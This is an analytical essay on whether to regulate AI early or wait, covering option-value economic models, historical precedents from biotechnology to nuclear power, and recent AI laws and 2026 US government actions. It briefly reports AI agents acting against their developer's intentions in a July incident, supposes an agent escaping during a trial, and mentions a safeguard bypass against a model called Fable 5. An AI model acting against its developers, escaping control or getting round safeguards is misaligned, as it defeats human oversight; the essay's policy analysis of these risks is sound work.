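Surveys, forecasts and test results show most clearly that AI has improved faster than people expected. Researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at everything moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, and both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress. This supports the premise that AI may become transformative within years. The economic data don't contradict that premise, which concerns what may happen soon, but they make it unreasonable to treat the transformation as an established fact.

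The evidence for very large, irreversible harm is more mixed. Cyber findings make large losses plausible even without extinction, and the July incident shows that agents can act against their developer's intentions on a large scale. But no incident has come close to causing irreversible harm, and the only evidence on extinction is still expert judgement. Some decisions are the same whether one accepts the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.4% or the median AI expert's 3%. For example, a rule that costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of the cases in which society loses 10,000 units is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 0.05%, so both should support it. If the loss were only 100 units, the threshold would be 5% and both should reject it.

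There is less evidence that particular measures would work. The Delphi experts expected unspecified precautions to remove nearly half of the worst risks. The July incident is more specific evidence. OpenAI had relevant warnings weeks before the attack and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, so better monitoring and a duty to investigate such signals might have prevented the break-in. None of these surveys, forecasts or investigations measured what such a duty would cost, so they don't show that precautions are cheap.

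## Whether waiting teaches more than it risks

Because the evidence on AI's dangers is incomplete, opponents of early rules want governments to wait for more evidence before regulating, while supporters want developers to wait for it before training or releasing more powerful models. Either kind of waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it and can still act on what they learn.

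### Option value

Economists have a standard way of thinking about such decisions, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. If a government leaves the land alone, it can still build there later, but it cannot restore the land after building. Waiting therefore has an extra value, because the government can use whatever it learns in the meantime. Economists call this quasi-option value, the kind of option value that matters here. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it arises only where there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

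Suppose that a new technology is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it to everyone now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

A government that could choose only between now and never would release it. But suppose a year of testing would reveal the truth. The government would then release the technology only if it was safe. If a benefit next year counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, waiting is worth

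0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55.

If testing reveals nothing, the government faces the same gamble a year later, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05. The chance to learn is therefore worth 8.55 − 4.05, or 4.5.

Now suppose that the danger can be discovered only by using the technology. The government could release it to a tenth of users for a year, which is worth 0.45, and then to everyone else if it proves safe. The second stage is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 9.5, or about 7.7, so the total is about 8.1.

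| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 4.5 |
| Wait a year, and testing reveals the truth | 8.55 |
| Wait a year, and testing reveals nothing | 4.05 |
| Release to a tenth first, and use reveals the truth | about 8.1 |

In this example, even weak tests justify a year's delay, as long as they would catch more than one in ten dangerous technologies. The result for the trial is less robust, because it assumes that a trial with a tenth of the users would do a tenth of the damage. An AI agent that escaped during a trial could do as much harm as one that escaped after a full release. If a dangerous technology would do all its damage even in the trial, the staged release is worth only about 3.6. That is worse than releasing to everyone at once, because society takes the whole risk for a tenth of the first year's benefit.

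Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that they argued for postponing development under this assumption. Economists who model AI disagree about whether the assumption holds, which explains much of their disagreement about policy.

### When time alone reveals the danger

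Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) keep the assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Those sectors continue to suffer damage, which grows as the technology becomes more capable.

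Let *μ* be the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* the yearly rate at which a disaster would then appear, and *η* the chance that a sector gets stuck. *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are what the sector produces with the old and new technologies, *gₒ* and *gₙ* are their growth rates, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *d* is the damage per unit of new output. In the simplest case, a sector should switch once

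*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *gₒ*) + (*d* − 1)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *gₙ*)].

The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the chance of getting stuck this year multiplied by the loss from then on. Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so sectors should switch one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before the disaster appears, and an even chance of getting stuck with it. Twenty years without a disaster then lower the probability that it is disastrous to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

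A better technology should spread more slowly because of the last term of the formula. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% a year is worth 500 times its first-year amount. The benefits grow too, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, whereas the loss in a sector that gets stuck is permanent. People who want faster AI development argue that delay gives up more when the benefits are larger. Acemoglu and Lensman show that larger benefits can also be a reason for caution if the same capabilities would make a disaster worse.

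This result depends on the size of the damage. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it faster. The very slow schedules also depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Their model also leaves out foreign rivals, who might adopt the technology in less than 40 years.

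Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A different tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a lot about every sector. A simpler policy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the riskiest ones until a set date. Because the model is about adoption, it supports limits on using AI in schools or power grids more directly than it supports limits on training frontier models.

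### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning and gets very different results. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it.

Suppose first that a government can withdraw the technology once it proves harmful. Let *b* be the benefit in each period, *D* the damage if the technology is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is, and *β* the weight on the second period. Full release is worthwhile if

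*b* − *μD* + *β*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0.

With *b* at 10, *D* at 100 and *β* at 0.9, this is true whenever the probability of harm is below about 17%. If the government could learn nothing, the limit would be 10%. A government that put the probability at 15% should therefore accept an expected loss of 5 in the first period, because it would then learn whether to continue.

If the government cannot withdraw the technology, the answer depends on what it thought beforehand. Gans calls a government optimistic if it would release the technology even without a chance to learn. These are the effects of learning on how much to release in the first period:

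| | Release can be undone | Release cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People learn through use | Release more | Optimists release less; pessimists may release more |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists release less; no change for pessimists |

An optimist holds back to avoid getting stuck with a harmful technology. A pessimist, who would otherwise release nothing, may allow limited use to find out whether their fear is justified.

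His assumption about learning also weakens the case for very small trials. In the earlier example, a release to a tenth of users was certain to reveal any danger. If it revealed a danger only a tenth of the time, the staged release would be worth 4.5, the same as releasing to everyone at once. The best trial would then cover 55% of users and be worth only 5.4. Yet Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. That advice is good if a small experiment can teach a lot, but less persuasive for rare dangers that a small group of users would probably never encounter.

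AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. The sepsis tool's weakness emerged only when hospitals used it. Gans gives a similar reason for doubting laboratory tests of AI in education, because a chatbot might demotivate students at first and help them later, once schools have adapted. But before Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview widely, it learned that the model could find serious software flaws. Testing before release is therefore more useful for finding dangerous abilities than for predicting how millions of people will behave.

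A company can undo the release of a model that runs on its own computers by switching it off, but it can't undo the publication of a model's weights. The first column of the table fits many everyday uses of hosted models, and the second fits open models. Neither fits extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. Gans is concerned with more ordinary harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more advanced systems.

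In a separate model with two competing lines of research, Gans finds that making developers liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. But the limits of liability for very large catastrophes still apply.

### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. He assumes that they know how dangerous AI is, so the paper does not account for learning.

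Each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and kills everyone with probability *q*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue as long as

*q* × *v* < *g*.

In the United States *v* is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI raises growth to 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the benefit is 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop immediately.

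As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. With a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
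|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so enormous wealth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 or above, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large gamble. Poorer people should generally accept more risk than richer ones because extra consumption benefits them more.

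Jones finds one major exception. If AI also lets people live much longer, they may reasonably accept large risks even if they are very risk-averse, because they would be risking years of life to gain more of them. Bostrom's timing calculation relies on the same effect.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a limit less than a hundredth of the 33% in the table above. Assuming a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, society should develop AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, even if AI would raise growth to 30% a year. The median superforecaster's estimate of about 0.4% would be too high. Better evidence about AI would not by itself reconcile the two limits, because no test of a model can show how much people should value extra wealth. Jones also says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so his model is more useful for showing what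 the answer depends on than for setting a limit.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the question changes. He now assumes that developers will build advanced AI, and that a one-off risk of extinction will arrive after about ten years. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, the best amount satisfies

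*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value and takes the risk to be 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times yearly consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

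Jones's full calculation gives higher figures. In the main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national output every year for a decade. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the average is above 8%, and most combinations give at least 1%. These results count only people already alive. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

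The effectiveness of spending is the least certain part of the calculation. In the main case, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that one year's entire national output would achieve half of that reduction. Nobody has measured either figure. With the same effectiveness but a risk below about 0.24%, the best amount to spend would be zero. Even 1% of output would be about $850 per American a year, and it is unclear how fast safety researchers could use that much money well. Like the earlier threshold *c*/(*rL*), the calculation needs an estimate of how much a precaution would help. It still makes a good case for spending more than now, because modest spending would be worthwhile even if its effectiveness were quite low.

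### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know whether people will learn about AI's dangers as time passes or by using AI, and may know less than the companies do. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works as well as possible despite this ignorance.

In one model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. It learns about the dangers as time passes and as it scales up. The company gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator could tax the company, cap the final scale or combine the two in complicated ways.

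Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple limit on scale does as well as any of these in the worst case. The regulator uses what it knows to work out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge. It forbids the company to go further, but the company can do as it likes below the limit. The regulator recalculates the limit as evidence arrives. The rule works because the company is more eager to scale up than the regulator is. If the company stays below the limit anyway, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something soon, so its caution does society no harm.

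They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later. This is useful because companies may not take a rule seriously if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

The "worst case" covers what the company might know and want, not how dangerous the technology might be. If the regulator is wrong about the danger, the limit will be wrong too. In the earlier example, the limit would be zero for the first year if testing could reveal the truth and a tenth if a small trial could. There would be no effective limit if neither could. The proof therefore doesn't show that AI development should slow down now. It also assumes that the regulator can observe how far a company has scaled up and can punish any breach severely enough to prevent it. Governments can't observe companies' internal work this closely.

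### What extra time would be used for

Waiting could make AI less dangerous, as well as giving people time to learn whether it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention that slower growth would give governments time to pass laws and researchers time to develop remedies. Amodei wants to use the extra time for alignment research, interpretability research on what happens inside models, and testing. These benefits depend on how the time is used, so a company that paused its most advanced research but used the spare chips to serve more customers would gain less from the delay.

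Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of this choice. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a company's computing power between developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the current model is and how fast the company is improving it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge *S*, which reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe:

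chance with safety knowledge = chance without it × *e*^(−*S*).

An increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the danger of every later model.

A regulator in the model makes two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, a maximum chance of catastrophe per month. The AI Futures Project has proposed 1% for each company, with outside assessors judging the risk. The second is a development deadline, the latest date by which the company may reach each level of capability, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake it. The regulator has to make both promises without knowing how productive safety research is. If the research is very productive, a short delay greatly improves safety, but if it isn't, keeping the risk below the ceiling could take years and break the deadline.

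### The ceiling, the deadline and the unknown

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take just under three months at the productivity Gan uses as his standard, and the whole task about 17 months.

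That fits within the 30 months available, but less productive research would take longer. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the standard, it would need more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because a company must also use some computing power to develop its models. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for the first year, then follows its original development plan a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the plan needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can use the rest for safety research.

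Under this policy, both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as the standard. At exactly 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, so they lose all of the services' value over two years and 13% over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the standard, the company would need to spend only seven and a half months on safety research alone. Customers would then lose about 4% of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8%. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore allow the same protection with a much smaller loss to customers.

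### Judged inputs

Neither the 8% nor the 75% is a forecast. Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75% and the year of delay that a rival would allow. The project also judged that a safety regime would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan assumes that this regime amounts to a year's pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to explain the reduction. The model cannot show that safety research works, because its standard value for research productivity comes from the project's judgement that it does.

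The 75% figure is also far above the medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from a lower figure would not change the productivity limits if the ceiling were lowered in proportion, but customers would then bear the same cost for a smaller absolute reduction in risk.

Another assumption is that lessons from weaker models still protect against stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the two-stage policy would need safety research to be more productive than the standard. This assumption also affects when to pause. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research works best at the start and reduces the risk from 75% to 15%. If later models made safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to pause would be about nine months in. Pausing then would leave a risk of 27%, compared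 with 30% for an immediate pause. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little depends on similar assumptions.

Slowing down can increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, rules reserving fixed shares of computing power for safety and for customers would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. In one version of the model, a pause that begins in roughly the last two months also adds more danger than it removes, because the current AI model is already very risky and little development remains that could benefit from the pause.

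Enforcing the ceiling would also be difficult because assessors would have to measure the monthly chance of catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to such estimates apply fully here. A rule about how companies use computing power would be easier to check, although Gan notes that inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Such a rule would set the dates of development, but the level of risk would remain uncertain.

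Some of the benefit requires no delay. A related paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying development. If the risk began at 25%, it would fall to 14%. These figures rest on the same kind of judgements, but they show that a government worried about losing a race could still ask companies to do more safety research.

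A second related paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much faster companies develop AI because they compete. In its scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to complete development that would take 69 months under a common rule in their joint interest. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In this model, the White House accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. The 69-month figure depends on inputs set by judgment, but the incentive to race does not depend on the exact numbers.

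### When the regulation is the irreversible step

Option value is often used to argue for restricting a technology, but it is equally an argument against restrictions that nobody can undo. The OECD's guidance notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible. A government that bans a technology may lose the researchers and companies that would have developed it, and an agency or industry that benefits from the ban may stop later governments from lifting it.

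In the release-or-wait example, a year's pause was worth 8.55 if testing revealed the truth. That assumed the government would end the pause if the technology proved safe. Suppose there is a probability *k* that the pause becomes permanent regardless, in which case society gets nothing. Waiting is then better than releasing now only if

8.55 × (1 − *k*) > 4.5,

which means that *k* must be below about 47%. If testing caught only half of all dangerous technologies, the pause would be worth 6.3 at most, and *k* would have to be below about 29%. These limits are generous, but they depend on a large possible loss. If a dangerous technology would cost 10 instead of 100, releasing it now would be worth 9 and waiting could not be worth more than 8.55, even with perfect tests and a pause that was certain to end.

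Opponents of early rules can also argue from the difficulty of reversing a mistake. If a law would be very hard to repeal and another year would teach legislators much more about what it should contain, they have a good reason to wait. Supporters can reply that a legislature has at least some chance of amending a bad law, whereas nobody can recall published weights or reverse an extinction. Both sides should prefer measures that produce information and are easy to end, such as incident reports or a short testing period. A permanent ban needs a much stronger justification because it gives up whatever people might have learned later.

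## Whether early rules can be well designed

Legislators have less reason to wait if they can write early rules that address the real dangers and are easy to correct. There are decades of evidence on what the first rules for older technologies achieved, although none of those technologies closely resembles AI. The AI laws and orders of the past few years are much closer to the present problem, but most have had little time to work.

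### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, and some of them worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. Leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes how the participants agreed that scientists should include containment in the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Experiments that looked almost harmless needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it.

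Nobody had fallen ill, and the participants knew how little they understood. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, they expected to estimate risks by intuition at first and refine the estimates as they learned more. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the American research, issued guidelines in 1976 and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored them. The guidelines included a procedure for amending them. Within a few years, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, researchers' experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the agency then relaxed most of the restrictions. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982, so the rules evidently did not stop the industry from growing.

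This was arguably a false alarm. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Francis Black of Yale had warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow cancer research. He was right that precautions have drawbacks, but these stayed small because the people who wrote the rules could loosen them quickly.

Because AI developers raise private money, no single agency can discipline them by withholding grants, as one could with biologists. Biologists could also test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and the results still held the following year, whereas tests of one AI model give much less reassurance about a more capable successor.

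### Aviation and nuclear power

Powered flight was 22 years old when Congress passed the first American aviation safety law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Under the act, the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. Airlines and aircraft makers had lobbied for it because crashes frightened away passengers and investors. Congress created what is now the FAA in 1958, after several mid-air collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. Many of today's detailed standards are responses to particular accidents.

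The Air Commerce Act of 1926 shows that a government can start certifying products while its standards are still crude, and improve them as it learns. The comparison between aviation and AI is closest for cyberattacks, where small incidents are frequent enough to learn from. But people who want an FAA for AI cannot cite aviation as proof that anyone can write good standards before accidents happen.

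The rules for nuclear power came before the industry. Under a 1954 law, private companies could build reactors only with a federal licence, and the first large American nuclear power station began operating in 1957. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released in an accident at an American commercial reactor. But building costs rose several-fold between the late 1960s and the 1980s, and utilities stopped ordering reactors for about thirty years. Researchers dispute how much of the increase came from regulation and how much from bad management, high interest rates and weak demand for electricity. Some of the most expensive rules came late and forced companies to redesign half-built plants.

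After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The accident had begun with a much smaller leak, which the operators misread. The commission also concluded that the rules had become so complicated that people equated compliance with safety.

Amodei makes nearly the same complaint, that rigid safety lists can put 95% of compliance work into minor requirements and still miss some of the largest risks. The figure is his impression rather than a measurement, but he writes that Anthropic saw this happen several times with its own voluntary policies.

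*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons AI scholars have drawn from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to the United Nations in 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. One lesson from its failure is that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it would lock in one country's lead. Another is that ambitious proposals can be politically possible for a short time in the early years of a disruptive technology, which is a reason to have them ready.

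### The early internet and social media

Thierer and *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) both credit light rules with helping the early internet flourish. The internet might also have flourished under slightly stricter rules, so its growth is weak evidence about any particular rule.

Congress passed some early internet rules, with very different results. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to children online, but the Supreme Court struck down that provision a year later. Section 230 of the same law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind, but it later shielded companies whose algorithms choose what billions of people see. An exemption can become as entrenched as a restriction because companies build their businesses around it.

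Restrictions on social media came late. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in 2023, 19 years after Facebook was founded, and Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. By then, enforcing an age limit meant checking the ages of people who had used these services for years. This partly fits the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easier to control before its effects are known than after. But researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so a few more years of AI use may not settle the arguments about its risks.

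### The search for false alarms

The largest attempt to count needless precautions is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which, as Irish Environment explains, critics alleged that governments had regulated a harm that never appeared. They found that only four were false alarms: an American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the reactions to saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never regulated at all. The rest of the report is largely about warnings that governments ignored. Its examples, as listed by The Nature Institute, include lead in petrol, tobacco, mercury in fish and DDT.

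Hansen and Tickner's count of four in 88 is good evidence against the claim that governments habitually overreact to early warnings, but it is not the error rate of precautionary rules. Their sample was complaints about overregulation, most of which they showed were wrong. Nobody can compile a similar list of useful products that a rule prevented, and the agency chose many of its other cases because the warnings had proved correct. The count is weaker evidence about AI, since most of the cases concern a single substance or product whose effects scientists could eventually measure.

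### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt at a binding law for frontier models. The legislature passed it in August 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety protocol, and keep the ability to shut the model down completely;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them;
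- hire an outside auditor every year;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass deaths from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The state could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computation used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones.

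Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and many critics argued that developers would stop publishing open models if they could be held liable for what others did with them. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei writes that he had mixed feelings because of his experience with rigid lists.

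Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in risky settings.

Governor Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, soon looked stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones of a few months earlier, and it reported that the main training run behind it had cost under $6 million. SB 1047 would not have covered that model. But the bill did address the dangers that worry governments in 2026, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems acting on their own. The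 first model to make the cyber danger obvious came from one of the large developers the bill was aimed at.

The bill also avoided some of the problem Amodei describes, because companies would have written their own protocols instead of following a fixed list. Its definition of an incident was broader than those in the later New York and Illinois laws. The theft of a model could have counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt, provided it clearly increased the risk of a critical harm.

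### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and medical devices. General-purpose models, which soon became the most important kind of AI, have no single use, so they did not fit these categories well. Legislators added separate duties for such models before the Act became law in 2024. If they had passed the law sooner, without those duties, they would have had to amend it almost immediately.

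EU lawmakers reopened the AI Act in 2026. The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, but the Act left the technical details to standards that were not ready, and many countries had not set up the bodies that would check compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) acknowledges that these delays made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". The amendment postpones the duties for uses such as hiring and credit assessment to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review explains.

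Other changes match both of Amodei's worries about fixed lists. The original Act required every company that provided or used AI to ensure that its staff understood the technology well enough. Legislators softened this duty after finding that it especially burdened smaller firms. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which could have made harmless product features count as high-risk. But the list of banned practices had a serious gap, so they added AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable safeguards that reflect the state of the art, rather than particular filters, so the duty becomes stricter as the technology improves.

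The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025. Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and they took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. A legislature can correct an early law within about eight months, though White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that this took a special fast track. Careful companies had already spent money preparing for the original deadline, and people who might be harmed by a faulty hiring system will wait 16 months longer for protection. The main duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

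### How compute thresholds age

Most of these laws identify dangerous models by the computation used in training, which becomes a worse measure every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train will take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that, so new models with the same abilities will fall below the legal threshold. Meanwhile, a developer that starts at a tenth of the threshold and triples its computation every year will cross it in a little over two years, even if its models are by then far behind the best.

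A fixed threshold thus misses some dangerous models and catches some ordinary ones. An official can correct the second error by raising the threshold, but only lowering it corrects the first. It therefore matters who can change the number, and in which direction:

| Rule | What brings a model into scope | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
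| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from an agency |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | A federal official, but only upwards |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Classified tests of cyber abilities | The director of the National Security Agency |

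Older technology rules had the same trouble. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer was fast enough to fall under American export limits written a few years earlier for supercomputers, and Apple advertised it as a weapon. The government had to keep raising the limits. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, still defends such published thresholds, because they let companies work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests a public threshold, based on computation or capability, that officials would update. Developers could use it to see whether they face a review, but the tests used in the review would be classified.

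### The order and the export controls of June 2026

The United States tried a capability test in the executive order of June 2, under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security argues that President Trump could not have lawfully created such a requirement without a statute.

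Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

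The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point. An unnamed White House official gave another account, calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Even if the danger was real, export controls were a poor way to deal with it. They normally restrict particular uses or destinations, but this order restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to tell its users' nationalities apart, the order would have cut off a hospital's security team in Canada and left an American criminal with access. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the order was an unpublished letter and that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register. Fable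 returned on July 1, after Anthropic had privately agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Other developers could not tell from this what they would have to do.

On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, calls this a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar view in June. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but kept it secret. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model.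 He objects that a president could now secretly favour one company or political party, and he wants Congress to grant a temporary power subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### Rules written after a disaster

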